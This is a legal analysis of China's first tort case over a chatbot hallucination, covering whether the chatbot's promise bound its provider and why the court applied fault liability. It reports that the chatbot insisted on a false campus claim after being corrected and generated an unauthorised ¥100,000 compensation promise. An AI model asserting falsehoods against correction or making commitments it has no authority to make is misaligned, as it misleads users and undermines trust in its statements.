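# The Hangzhou Internet Court's ruling on an AI hallucination and a chatbot's promise of compensation

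## What happened between the user and the chatbot, and what did the court decide?

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court, in eastern China, dismissed a damages claim by a man surnamed Liang against the company behind a chatbot. The chatbot had given him false information about a university campus and then generated a promise to pay him ¥100,000 (about US$14,400) if the information was wrong. Chinese courts and newspapers describe the case as the country's first tort suit over an AI "hallucination", which is false content that a language model presents as fact. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim compensation.

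Liang asked for only ¥9,999, but the case interested lawyers because the judges had to use general rules of private law to decide who bears the loss when a chatbot's answer is false.

### The exchange and the lawsuit

The defendant is a technology company that developed its own large language model (software that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next). It uses the model to run a general-purpose app for writing text and looking up information. The court's summary does not name the company, and *China court weighs liability in first generative AI 'hallucination' dispute* (2026), from the legal news service MLex, calls it "an unidentified technology company".

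The most detailed account is 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a 28 January page in the legal newspaper of Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province. Its main text is by two writers for the People's Court Daily, the newspaper of China's Supreme People's Court. By this account, Liang accepted the user agreement in March 2025, registered and began using the app. On 29 June 2025, during the weeks when Chinese school-leavers choose where to apply, he asked it about admission to a university. The answer contained false information about one of the university's campuses.

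Liang corrected the chatbot and scolded it, but it kept generating replies that said the campus existed. It also generated a proposal to settle the argument by giving the user ¥100,000 if the content was wrong. Its output acknowledged the error only after he gave the app the admissions information from the university's official website. It then generated advice to sue for compensation in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

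The local daily 杭州日报, in *如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元* (2026), quotes Liang's rebuke as "You liar! There is no such campus." The state news agency Xinhua, in a report that 浙江法治报 (2026) printed on 2 April, identifies the institution as a vocational college in the south-western province of Yunnan. Xinhua also found a prominent warning on the app's page telling users to treat the content as reference only and to check it carefully.

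Liang followed the chatbot's advice. He filed suit on 25 July 2025, according to Xinhua, and demanded about a tenth of the promised sum. He argued that the false information had misled him and that the chatbot had promised compensation. The harm he claimed was a missed chance to apply and the money he had spent checking the information and pursuing his rights.

The company answered with three defences:

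- A model had generated the conversation, so the promise was no declaration of intent. In Chinese private law that term means an outward expression of the will to create a legal effect, such as an offer or a binding promise.
- The company had taken the care that the law expected of it and was therefore not at fault.
- Liang had suffered no actual loss.

The court agreed with the company on all three and dismissed the claim. Neither side appealed, and the judgment took effect. The company has since adjusted the app's algorithm to make its output more accurate, according to a later report on the news site 环球网 (Huanqiu).

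### Which account to trust

The court had not published the full judgment by February 2026. Outsiders know the case through the court's summary, interviews with one of its judges, and articles that lawyers and journalists based on those sources. The articles conflict in several places.

Sources disagree about when the court ruled. A note by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, which a legal website republished as CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), dates the ruling to December 2025. It cites a notice of 29 December 2025 on the court's official account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform. Seagull Song and Wang Mo, who wrote the note, had already published the same text on 12 January (宋 and 王, 2026), two weeks before the national press reported the case. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, also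 gives 29 December as the day the court made the case public. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026.

The court dismissed the case in December, though most newspapers did not notice until January. According to the title of the court's notice, the judgment had already taken legal effect, which rules out a January judgment. In late January, the English-language news site Sixth Tone also reported in *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* that the dismissal had come "last month".

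The reports also differ on what exactly the chatbot got wrong, though the court's reasoning does not depend on this detail. Sixth Tone and *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026), an article in the weekly Beijing Review, refer to a "nonexistent campus". *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000*, by a different Li (2026) for a Shanghai news service, says the chatbot gave the wrong location for a main campus, and the Gowling WLG note refers to an incorrect address. Xiao Wan, who heads the Hangzhou court's cross-border trade tribunal, told reporters that the error concerned the main campus. These versions may well describe the same mistake. If the chatbot placed the college's main campus in a town where the college has none, then the location was wrong and "there is no such campus" was a fair reply. This is a guess, but it fits the People's Court Daily text, in which the quarrel was over whether the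 campus existed.

The sources' disagreement over when the chatbot made the promise matters more. The People's Court Daily text places it mid-argument, after Liang first corrected the chatbot and before he produced the official information. Sixth Tone puts it after he had shown his evidence. *AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元* (黎, 2026), a Guangzhou newspaper article, opens by saying that the service had made the promise beforehand. That would make it look like a standing guarantee, which a company might well decide to offer its customers, but the court was considering a sentence that a model generated during a heated exchange with a man who already believed the information was false. The sources also disagree, less importantly, about when the advice to sue came. The Hangzhou daily, Xinhua and Huanqiu join it to the promise, while the People's Court Daily text puts it after the concession.

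The sources also differ on two details about Liang. Xinhua reports that he found the app in June 2025 while searching for information on colleges, three months after the People's Court Daily says he registered. The registration date has some legal weight because he accepted the user agreement when he registered, and the agreement contained one of the company's warnings. The Hangzhou daily and the Shanghai news service say that he was asking on behalf of a younger brother or sister who was applying to university, but the court's summary mentions only Liang's own lost chance to apply.

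The People's Court Daily text deserves the most trust on all these points. It comes from the judiciary's own newspaper, dates the events in order, and appeared beside comments by Xiao Wan and by Cheng Xiao, a professor of tort law at Tsinghua University. The Hangzhou daily repeats its paragraphs on the law almost word for word, so the two do not independently confirm each other on the law. The King & Wood Mallesons note is a useful second source for the legal reasoning because it predates the press coverage and cites the court's notice.

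Articles from the middle of 2026 need more caution. The Guangzhou piece, from June, presents the case as newly disclosed by the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, the next court up, but it summarizes the holdings accurately. Two articles published on the Sina news portal within a minute of each other on 11 August are much worse. 机型实测站 (2026), in *老板讲人工和AI的区别*, dates the ruling to August 2026 and reports that users, platforms and developers must all bear liability. 实测攻略辑 (2026), in *杭州互联网法院AI幻觉案落槌*, gives the same date and says the ruling contains a complete "chain of responsibility" from user to developer. The court did hold that providers owe duties of care, but it found that this company had met them and did not order anyone to pay. The first of the two articles is labelled at the end as AI-generated.

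MLex noted that the judiciary itself called this China's "first" such case. Dang reported in the South China Morning Post that the top court's annual work report in March 2026 cited an unspecified case about an error in a generative AI service. The court may again have had Liang's case in mind, since it fits that description.

### Hallucinations and internet courts

In a comparison of 37 models, the University of Hong Kong's business school (港大經管學院, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that looks plausible but contradicts the facts or strays from the context of the conversation. It calls the first type a factual hallucination and the second a failure of faithfulness. A factual hallucination may garble something well known or invent an event or a figure. The chatbot's error about the campus was a factual hallucination.

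In February 2025, Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in Harvard's Misinformation Review, gives this example and attributes such errors to probabilistic systems that have no understanding of accuracy and no intent to deceive. The same mechanism can produce statements about what the service itself will do, such as the chatbot's promise of ¥100,000 to Liang. Sixth Tone describes a security guard whom a chatbot offered ¥100,000 for his poetry, with a date for signing the contract. *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* (2026), an article in the national Legal Daily (法治日报), opens with a diner in Zhenjiang who arrived at a restaurant in May 2026 with a chatbot's confirmation of his table and learned that the restaurant took no bookings through the app.

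China has specialised internet courts in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, the first of which opened in Hangzhou in 2017. They hear disputes that arise online, such as those over internet purchases or online copyright, and conduct most of their proceedings online. They began ruling on generative AI early. *China*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes a Beijing decision of November 2023 that recognised an AI-generated image as a copyright work, and a Guangzhou judgment of February 2024 that held a provider liable for infringing copyright. The Hangzhou court has itself found an AI platform liable for letting users create and share models that generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the platform appealed and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment. Rights holders brought these infringement cases, whereas Liang was a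 user complaining that the chatbot's answer was untrue. Nobody appealed in his case, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning.

### What a claimant must prove

The general rule of Chinese tort law stands in Article 1165, paragraph 1, of the Civil Code: whoever through fault infringes another's rights or interests and so causes harm must answer for it. This is fault liability. A claimant who wants damages has to establish

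- conduct by the defendant that wrongfully infringed a right or interest of the claimant,
- fault,
- harm, and
- a causal link between the conduct and the harm.

If one of these is missing, the claim fails. Fault means intention or negligence. Cheng Xiao's paper on AI and defamation, *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (程, 2026), defines negligence as a failure to take care that one should and could have taken. Fault matters when someone wants money, but Cheng notes that a person whose reputation is under attack can ask a court to stop the infringement without proving fault or harm.

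Strict liability removes the second item on the list, fault. The main example is product liability: if a defect makes a kettle explode and burn someone, the manufacturer pays, however careful it was. A plumber provides a service, so he owes nothing if a pipe bursts after competent work. In Liang's case, the choice between the two rules decided whether the company's precautions mattered. Even under product liability, he would have had to show a defect, actual harm and a causal link.

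Under fault liability, providers can still be held liable if they have been careless. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law told the Legal Daily that a platform cannot use "hallucination" as an excuse if it has neglected its duty of care or led users to rely unreasonably on its AI.

The court also considered the kind of harm involved. Chinese law protects certain rights against everyone, including property and personality rights (such as rights in one's name, image, reputation and privacy). Liang claimed only a lost opportunity and some expenses. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that does not follow from injury to a protected right. The court said that a loss of this kind does not by itself make the defendant's conduct wrongful, so the judges had to ask whether the company had breached a duty of care.

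### The Interim Measures

The court looked to the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services to determine the company's duties. The Measures, which came into force in August 2023, are administrative rules issued by government departments, not the legislature. They apply to providers, meaning any person or body that uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface that other software can call. In Liang's case, the provider had also developed the model.

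Providers' duties range from training to handling complaints. They must work to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data (Article 7). If people label that data, the provider must write clear rules for them and check samples of their work (Article 8). Providers must not generate content the law forbids. When they discover illegal content, they must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (for instance, by further training) and report to the authorities (Article 14).

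The duty on accuracy is less strict. Article 4(5) requires effective measures to "improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content", which the court read as a duty to make an effort, not to guarantee a correct result. The Measures refer throughout to providing a "service", but they also give providers the responsibility of a producer of online content, which sounds more like a publisher's position than a tool-maker's.

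The Civil Code, not the Measures, determines when a user can claim damages, but the Measures are relevant to whether the provider was at fault. Cheng argues that a provider who breaches a statutory duty meant to keep output accurate should be considered negligent for that reason alone.

### The court's three questions

The court organised the case around three questions and answered each in the company's favour.

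1. **Did the promise of ¥100,000 have legal effect?** It did not, because an AI system is not a civil subject (a person or body that can hold rights and duties) and so cannot make a declaration of intent, and in these circumstances the generated text did not count as the company's declaration either.
2. **Does fault liability or strict product liability apply?** Fault liability applies, because the court classed the chatbot as a service and not as a product.
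3. **Did the company's conduct make it liable?** It did not, because the company had given prominent warnings and used accepted technical means to reduce errors, while Liang had proved neither a loss nor any effect of the false answer on a decision about where to apply.

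## Could the chatbot's promise bind the company?

The ¥100,000 promise could have been binding either as the chatbot's own promise or as a promise by the company that ran it. The court rejected both possibilities. It is easy to accept that the chatbot could not bind itself, since it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. The conclusion that the company was not bound needs more argument, because companies routinely make contracts through software, and a railway could not refuse to honour a ticket just because a computer had sold it.

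### What makes a promise binding

Under Article 133 of the Civil Code, a civil subject creates, changes or ends legal relations by a declaration of intent. Civil subjects are natural persons, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations such as partnerships.

Most binding promises form part of a contract, which usually needs an offer and an acceptance. Under Article 472, an offer must be specific and definite, and it must show that its maker intends to be bound once the other side accepts. The promise to Liang named a sum and a condition, so it was fairly definite, but it is much less clear whose intention it showed, if anyone's.

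Under Article 142, courts interpret a declaration addressed to someone else by starting from its words and reading them in light of any related terms, the nature and purpose of the transaction, custom and good faith. They apply a largely objective test based on how a sensible recipient would have understood the words, so a company cannot escape a deal merely by proving that no employee had it in mind. Under Article 140, conduct can also amount to a declaration, but silence can do so only where the law, an agreement or the parties' past dealings give it that meaning.

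Companies also act through other people. An agent who acts within his authority and in the principal's name binds the principal (Articles 161 and 162), and an employee doing his job binds his employer in the same way (Article 170). If an agent exceeds his authority, the deal binds the principal only if the principal approves it afterwards or the other party had reason to believe that the agent had authority. Lawyers call the second case apparent agency (Article 172).

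Someone who acted under a serious misunderstanding can ask a court or an arbitration body to cancel the transaction, but the transaction is not automatically void (Article 147). In 2022 the Supreme People's Court extended this rule to messages that a third person relays incorrectly. A seller whose messenger misstates the price is therefore bound unless the transaction is cancelled. Someone who sees a chatbot as a faulty messenger might argue that the company should likewise be bound by the chatbot's promise unless it obtains a cancellation.

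### The court's four reasons

The account in 浙江法治报 lists four reasons why the promise was not the company's declaration:

1. An AI is not a civil subject, so it cannot be the company's messenger, agent or representative.
2. The company did not use the model as a tool to set or convey an intention of this kind.
3. General social understanding and trade practice gave Liang no reasonable ground to trust a randomly generated "promise".
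4. No evidence showed that the company had ever outwardly expressed a willingness to stand by what the AI generated.

The court used these reasons to answer four different arguments for holding the company to the promise: the chatbot was its agent, the company was making promises through the chatbot, a sensible user would have thought the promise genuine, and the company had agreed to be bound by the chatbot's output. Liang might have succeeded on any one of them, so the court had to deal with them all.

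The point about civil subjects is sound for agents and legal representatives. The Code's list of civil subjects does not include software, an agent must be someone who can act in law, and a company's legal representative is a human officer. The point is less clear for messengers. A messenger only delivers a declaration that someone else has already made, which is why a small child can be one. A fax machine does the same without any legal standing. If the company had decided to offer Liang ¥100,000 and had sent the offer through the app, it would not have mattered whether the app was a civil subject.

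Without legal personality, an AI therefore cannot make a promise for itself or act as an agent in the legal sense, but a company could still make its own declarations through a machine. Li, in Beijing Review, took the ruling to mean that AI is legally "a tool provided by its creator". That is a fair description, but it does not obviously help the company, since people are normally responsible for what they do with their tools. The next question is who was using this tool, and for what.

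### Contracts made by software

Chinese law covers contracts made by software. In China Daily's English version, Article 48 of the *Electronic Commerce Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018) provides that making or performing a contract through an "automatic information system" has "legal effect on the parties using such a system".

An online shop is the standard case. The seller sets the prices and delivery terms and configures the software. When a customer clicks "buy", the software checks the stock and confirms the order. The seller owes the goods, even though nobody at the shop knows about the sale and the software is not a civil subject. He declared his intention in advance and in general terms, and the software applied it to one customer. If the court's first reason were enough by itself, he would owe nothing.

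Liang would still have had trouble using Article 48. The Chinese text of the law excludes services that provide content over networks, such as news, audio and video programmes, publications and cultural products (Article 2). A chatbot that writes text and looks up information may or may not count as such a service. The Interim Measures treat providers as content producers, which would help the company argue that the law did not apply.

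The more serious obstacle is that the company was arguably using the system to perform a contract, the user agreement, under which it supplied Liang with generated text. On that view, the answers about the campus were the company's performance, good or bad, but a sentence within the text offering money to settle an argument did not necessarily make a new contract. Similarly, a publisher performs its contract by delivering a novel, but it does not owe anyone a reward that a character offers in the story.

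The court also called the promise random, but a rule like Article 48 need not be limited to software that follows fixed rules. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template from the UN's trade law commission that countries may enact, covers automated systems whether or not they operate deterministically. Under its Article 5, a contract does not lose its validity merely because no human reviewed what the system did. A later provision prevents a party from relying on an action by the other party's system if it knew or should have known that the other party could not reasonably have expected that action. Liang would probably have failed that test because the promise was so unexpected, not because a random process produced it.

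The Supreme People's Court has not added a special rule for chatbots' promises. 刘 (2026), in *涉AI换脸拟声、“AI幻觉”侵权等，最高法发布首个人工智能纠纷案件裁判规则*, outlines the 24 articles of the court's September 2026 opinions on AI disputes. The only contracts in the outline are technology contracts, which appear in the part on intellectual property. The top court explained that it had deliberately left gaps where consensus was still hard to reach. The general law of declarations therefore still determines who is responsible for a chatbot's promise.

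### What the company did and what Liang could believe

The court's conclusion rests mainly on its finding that the company did not use the model to set or convey an intention to pay. According to the fuller account in the King & Wood Mallesons note, there was no evidence that the company had used the app as a "programmatic tool" to preset, transmit or express a specific intention to take on liability for compensation. This is convincing on the facts, because no sensible company would authorise a payment of ¥100,000 to every user who received a wrong answer about a campus.

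The word "specific" could cause trouble in later cases, however. The online shop has no specific intention about the sale at three in the morning either. If judges required a human decision behind each sentence, a generative chatbot could never bind anyone, even if a shop had installed it to take orders. If a company only needs to have let the software handle a certain kind of business, the shop must honour the orders its chatbot takes, but the company in Liang's case still owes nothing, because it had not let its chatbot handle compensation. The second reading fits Article 48 much better, but the published accounts of the judgment are compatible with both.

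A user who has to prove that the company set up its model to make offers may also find this hard, because the instructions to the model are in the company's own files and the user has never seen them. This probably made no difference to Liang, but it could matter a good deal to a customer in a dispute with a shop.

The third reason, about reliance, is best understood through Article 142's standard of a sensible recipient. Liang had just rejected what the chatbot said about a campus, so its promise of ¥100,000 would have been hard to believe. Li, writing for the Shanghai news service, called the promise a "wager", which fits because people in arguments offer such bets without expecting anyone to collect.

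Liang could reasonably have replied that a promise to pay for inaccurate content does not contradict a warning that content might be inaccurate. A shop may warn customers that its second-hand goods have flaws and still give a money-back guarantee. But a person at the shop wrote that guarantee, whereas the chatbot generated Liang's, so the app's warnings applied to it too. Even so, a notice that the chatbot cannot make commitments for the company would have addressed this argument more directly. The user agreement may have contained such a notice, since Cheng Xiao, commenting on the case in 浙江法治报, lists the agreement's express terms among the things the court weighed on this issue.

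Social understanding and trade practice also change. The court was judging what a user could reasonably believe about a general chatbot in June 2025. As businesses use such systems for more of their dealings with customers, a court will need new evidence of what people expect before it can rely on this reason again.

The fourth reason, that the company had never shown a willingness to stand by the output, would be too strict as a general requirement. Shops do not put up notices saying that they will honour what their sales assistants tell people, because giving someone the job is enough. The lack of such a statement counted against Liang only because the company had not given its chatbot a job in which making commitments is normal.

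Even if the promise had counted as the company's, Liang might not have collected ¥100,000. A court could have treated it as a gift, which a donor can generally revoke before handing it over under Article 658. It could also have treated the sum as agreed damages for bad service, which a court may reduce under Article 585 if they far exceed the real loss. The judges did not need to consider these questions because they had decided that the company had promised nothing.

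### Who should bear the risk

Many people will feel that this lets companies off too lightly. A company with a public chatbot profits from the conversations. It also chooses the model and can try to filter out promises of money, while the user can do neither. On this view, the company should bear the risk of whatever the chatbot generates, as a Canadian tribunal held when Air Canada's chatbot misstated a refund rule.

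Chinese consumer advocates take a similar view of merchants' chatbots. In the People's Daily's *AI客服承诺不实怎么办* (2026), an official of the China Consumers Association accepts that a customer-service chatbot cannot bear civil liability, but argues that its output is part of the merchant's service because the merchant deployed it as a business tool. Ma Shujuan, in the Legal Daily's *人工智能不能成商家避责“挡箭牌”* (2026), objects to merchants who refuse to honour a chatbot's promise by claiming that AI answers do not represent the company's position or have no legal force. The company in the Hangzhou case used much the same defence and won the case.

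The best argument against binding the company is that Liang had no good reason to rely on the chatbot's promise. The law enforces promises largely to protect people who had good reason to rely on them, and the only thing Liang is known to have done because of the promise was to sue. Users' prompts also steer what a chatbot writes. If every generated sentence bound the company, the largest awards would go to the users most skilled at getting a model to name a large sum.

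A legal system could make a company pay for losses caused by its chatbot's false statements without making it keep every promise the chatbot generates. Someone who misses a deadline because of a false answer has lost something, unlike someone who is refused a windfall he never had reason to expect.

This reply protects a company only as long as users have no good reason to believe the chatbot. Ivy Liang of Gowling WLG advises that hallucinated promises do not bind providers but that clear warnings are essential "to avoid reliance risk". A warning cannot always be enough, though, because a shop could then let its chatbot close sales and disown the ones it regretted. The Civil Code's rules on standard terms set some limits. A business must draw customers' attention to terms that reduce its liability (Article 496), and a term that reduces it unreasonably is void (Article 497).

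Ma's merchants used their chatbots for a different purpose than the company in Hangzhou did. 黎 reports that the court limited its finding to the circumstances of the case, which leaves room for a different result when a chatbot serves a different purpose.

### Three variations

For example, a customer might ask an online shop's own chatbot what happens if a parcel arrives broken, and be told that the shop will refund the full price. The chatbot is still not a civil subject, but the other three reasons against binding the company don't apply. The shop installed the chatbot to tell customers the terms of sale, customers ordinarily rely on such answers, and by giving it that job the shop showed that it would stand by the answers.

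Li Peiran, a judge's assistant at the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court, says in the Beijing Daily's *电商智能客服的承诺算不算数？* (2026) that a clear and specific answer from a shop's official chatbot can become part of the sales contract, such as a promise of a full refund for goods damaged in transit. Li does not consider a vague reply, such as that the shop will do its best to sort things out, a guarantee of payment. Li would also look at the product page, the order terms and later messages, and would not hold the shop fully to an obvious error that the customer noticed or should have noticed. Li's comments to the newspaper are not a ruling, but they fit the Code's rules on interpretation.

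The harder case is a chatbot that invents a refund rule more generous than the shop's real one. If a court required a specific intention behind each answer, the second reason would apply again and the shop would not be bound. If a general decision to let the chatbot explain terms is enough, the shop has to honour the invented rule unless the error was obvious or a court cancels the deal for serious misunderstanding.

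The People's Daily article describes an ordinary dispute of this kind. A buyer surnamed Gong said that a used-car platform's official chatbot had told him the ¥28,700 price included the fees for transferring ownership and for number plates. He paid a ¥2,000 deposit, but a salesperson then asked for another ¥1,000 for the transfer, and Gong asked only for his deposit back. A price that includes these fees is entirely believable, and Gong paid money because of it.

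If Gong had asked another company's general-purpose chatbot the same question, his position would have been close to Liang's. Both Li Peiran and the Consumers Association distinguish a merchant's own chatbot from a third party's general model, whose answers do not normally bind the merchant.

An AI agent that makes purchases acts for the user and has authority to buy. *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), an article in the business news outlet Yicai, gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to find a flight from Beijing to Hangzhou for the next morning and book a window seat. The agent searches and orders through the user's account. The article applies the Code's agency rules to this purchase only by analogy and does not grant the software any legal standing.

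The court's first reason still holds, but the other three do not apply to the person who gave the instruction. He used the software to convey his decision to buy, the airline had good reason to take an order from his account seriously, and by letting the agent use the account he showed that he would stand by the order. The same is true of a company that uses an agent to order office supplies. The agent's developer is not normally a party to the purchase.

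*你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026) reports that at a Fudan University seminar, Bao Dingyurui, a law scholar at Renmin University, proposed turning this into a rule. What an agent communicates to another party on a person's instructions would count as that person's own declaration of intent, perhaps with an exception for public safety and for major personal or property interests. Li Shigang of Fudan worried that nobody could say in advance which interests were major, and that a vague exception would make transactions less secure.

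The outcome is less clear when the agent departs from its instructions. If it books an afternoon flight, the airline sees only a valid order, so the booking would probably bind the user, by analogy with apparent agency. The user might then have a claim against the agent's provider. But if the agent also generates a promise to pay the airline a ¥100,000 bonus, all four of the court's reasons apply again, because nobody gave it that task and no airline would believe the promise.

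Companies can avoid some of these disputes by asking the user to confirm. *阿宝、小微和豆包* (张, 2026) compares the agents in China's main consumer apps. Switching to the AI version of the payment app Alipay authorises its agent by default to use all the app's services, but the user must still confirm payments separately. The user then makes the declaration himself, and the software only prepares it. A Chinese policy document on AI agents, described by the website Geopolitechs, similarly reserves the final decision to the user. It separates decisions that people must always make themselves from those they may authorise an agent to make and those an agent may make alone.

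**A company advertises a payment for wrong answers.** Suppose the company behind Liang's chatbot had announced on its website that it would pay ¥100,000 to any user who received a false answer about a university. The company would have made the declaration itself, so neither the chatbot's legal status nor whether the company had used the model to convey anything would matter. Users could reasonably believe an official announcement, which would also be the outward expression that the court found missing.

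Under the Code, a public declaration takes effect on publication (Article 139), and someone who publicly offers a reward for a particular act must pay whoever performs it (Article 499). The reward rule fits an advertisement asking users to find and report errors. A plain guarantee of accuracy would more naturally be an offer to customers or a term of the service. Most advertisements only invite people to make offers, but one that is definite enough and shows an intention to be bound is itself an offer (Article 473).

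Disputes would then be about the wording of the advertisement, such as what counts as a false answer and whether each user can claim only once. A user who tricked the model into an error to collect the money would probably get nothing, because under Article 159 a condition counts as unfulfilled if the person who benefits from it improperly brought it about.

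## Why did the court treat the chatbot as a service and not as a product?

Once the court had decided that the company had promised nothing, Liang could win only in tort, where the company argued that it had been careful. That argument was a complete defence if the chatbot was a service, but irrelevant if it was a product, because strict liability would then apply.

Under Article 1166 of the Civil Code, a Chinese court can impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, only where a statute provides for it. The closest provision for a chatbot is Article 1202, which makes a producer liable when a defect in its product harms someone. The Code does not define "product", but an older statute, the Product Quality Law, does.

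### The definition and the regulation

Article 2 of the Product Quality Law defines "products" almost circularly, as products that have been processed or manufactured and are for sale. It excludes construction projects, though not the materials and equipment used in them, and does not mention software. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2025* (2025) uses the English word "goods", which suggests physical things, but the Chinese text does not require a product to be physical. EU legislation counts software as a product, while American courts, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*, are still debating which approach suits AI.

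The Hangzhou court relied on the Interim Measures, specifically Article 2, paragraph 1, which sets out their scope, according to the King & Wood Mallesons note. The app fell within that scope, so the court classed it as a generative AI service and not a product.

This is a weak argument by itself. The paragraph determines which businesses must follow the Measures and doesn't deal with compensation. The Measures are departmental rules, which rank below statutes and so cannot narrow the Product Quality Law. The two categories can also overlap. A garage that fits new brake pads provides a service and supplies a product, and if the pads are defective, the customer can bring a product liability claim against their maker.

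Even the regulators' use of the word "service" is not entirely clear. In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (2025), Xiong Qi, a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, argues that China's governance documents do not properly separate providing content from providing a service. Xiong is writing about copyright, where this confusion leaves courts unsure which rules to apply to an AI platform, but the same difficulty arises here.

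The court did not stop at the word, though. 浙江法治报 lists four further considerations:

- The service has no specific, particular use, and there is no reasonable and workable standard for inspecting its quality.
- The information it generates is not normally highly dangerous in the sense of the Civil Code's rules on torts.
- Providers cannot sufficiently foresee and control that information.
- Strict liability might burden providers unduly and hold back the AI industry.

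### Uses and quality standards

Article 2 of the Product Quality Law does not limit products to things with a specific use. A kitchen knife, a sheet of steel and a personal computer all have many uses, and all are products. Inspection standards appear in the law's definition of a defect, in Article 46, which describes a defect as an unreasonable danger to people's safety or to other people's property. A product that fails a national or industry standard protecting health and safety is defective. Where no such standard exists, a court can still apply the test of unreasonable danger.

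Chinese courts already do this with software in cars. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, describe a case from Huaihua in Hunan province about automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver fails to react. A buyer had relied on the seller's marketing and then found that the system was far more limited. According to the manual, the system only assisted the driver, but the court still found the car defective because it did not meet consumers' reasonable expectations of safety. They also describe a case from Taizhou in Jiangsu with the opposite result. That system could not detect certain targets in some situations, but the manual included a clear notice of this, and the court found no unreasonable danger.

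So the lack of a fixed standard does not prevent a court from applying product liability to a new technology. The Taizhou decision also suggests that the Hangzhou company's warnings could have helped it under either rule.

The court's point makes more sense if the court was worried about what would count as a defect in a chatbot. Xiao Wan, the Hangzhou judge who commented on the case in 浙江法治报, argues that traditional products have a clear and fairly fixed physical form, function and range of risks. A generative model responds to open-ended instructions, and nobody can fully reproduce any one of its outputs. It also produces some false answers even when it works as designed.

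China has a national standard on the basic security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, but it is not a test of whether an answer about a college is true. Engineers can measure how often a model is wrong, as in the University of Hong Kong's comparison of 37 models, but an error rate describes the model as a whole. A judge would still have to decide what rate was acceptable for a general-purpose chatbot in June 2025. That is very close to asking whether the company had done what a competent developer could do, which is the question under fault liability.

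### High danger belongs to another rule

The court's remark about danger is correct but does not bear on whether the chatbot is a product. "High danger" is the condition of a separate kind of strict liability in Articles 1236 to 1244 of the Civil Code. Those articles cover nuclear facilities, civil aircraft, explosives, strong poisons, high-speed rail and similar hazards. Product liability has no such condition, so makers of kettles and toys are strictly liable for defects even though these products are not highly dangerous.

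The remark is useful because someone who accepted that the chatbot was a service might still have argued for strict liability under Article 1236, and the court ruled that out. But the court said only what is "normally" the case, so a claimant could still make the argument about a system whose output is more hazardous than a college's address.

In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu (2026) distinguishes legal risk from mere danger and argues that calling an AI activity "high-risk" cannot by itself justify strict liability. Wu thus disagrees with much of the debate about AI regulation, where lawmakers often place heavier duties on riskier systems.

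### Foresight, control and the defence for undiscoverable defects

It is odd to reject product liability because a company could not foresee a particular failure, since strict liability exists largely for such cases. A manufacturer may not know which of a million kettles will fail, but it still has to pay for the harm when one does.

Control is also a matter of degree. In his paper on AI and defamation, Cheng Xiao argues that providers have substantial technical control over whether output is true. They select the training data, direct the people who label it, and choose the algorithm and training goals that shape what the model learns. Cheng says the developer sets the probabilities in advance and does not intervene in each answer. He accepts that this control is incomplete, because users' prompts, bad data and the limits of current technology also affect the result. By this reasoning, the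 company could not determine what its chatbot would tell Liang about one campus, but it could do a lot to make such answers false less often. Cheng concludes that the output is the provider's own conduct, but he still thinks liability should depend on fault.

Chinese courts have not always given control so much weight. Covington's *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) finds two possible approaches in rulings on infringement by generative AI. Some judges held the provider liable regardless of its ability to control the output, and considered that ability only when assessing damages. Others looked at the provider's involvement and control to decide whether it was liable at all. The Hangzhou court took an approach like the second. Earlier rulings do not bind later courts in China, so the two approaches can coexist.

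The Product Quality Law has its own answer to unforeseeable defects. Under Article 41, a producer escapes liability if it proves that

- it never put the product into circulation,
- the defect did not exist when it did so, or
- science and technology at that time could not yet discover the defect.

Lawyers call the last of these the development-risk defence. It weakens the court's argument because the legislature has already decided how far ignorance should excuse a producer, and it requires the producer to prove the defence.

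However, the defence would not have protected the company very well, because it covers defects that nobody could discover, and developers have known about hallucinations for years. The company itself warned users that answers might be wrong. If a court treated the tendency to hallucinate as a defect, Article 41 would not excuse it, because the defect was discoverable even though nobody could fully remove it. Arguing that the specific error was undiscoverable would not have helped, since a manufacturer who knows that one kettle in ten thousand will explode cannot rely on not knowing which one. The more promising argument would have been that a known and clearly disclosed tendency to err is not an unreasonable danger, as in the Taizhou braking case.

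Timing is also a difficulty. A kettle enters circulation once, but a developer may change an online model every few weeks, so it is uncertain which date should count. Fault liability avoids this problem because it depends on the provider's conduct when the harm occurred. Courts can also use the idea behind the defence when they assess fault. Zhang Hongtao and Zhang Han of Guangxi University, in *生成式人工智能产品责任认定研究* (2024), discuss the "existing technology level" as a standard for deciding fault, which courts should assess for both the period and the industry.

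### Would the other label have helped Liang?

Product liability probably would not have helped Liang. Article 46 defines a defect as a danger to people or property, and a false statement about a college campus endangers neither. The Supreme People's Court widened product liability in September 2024, when it confirmed that buyers can also claim for damage to the defective product itself, such as a car that burns out, as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains. But Liang claimed only for a missed opportunity and some expenses.

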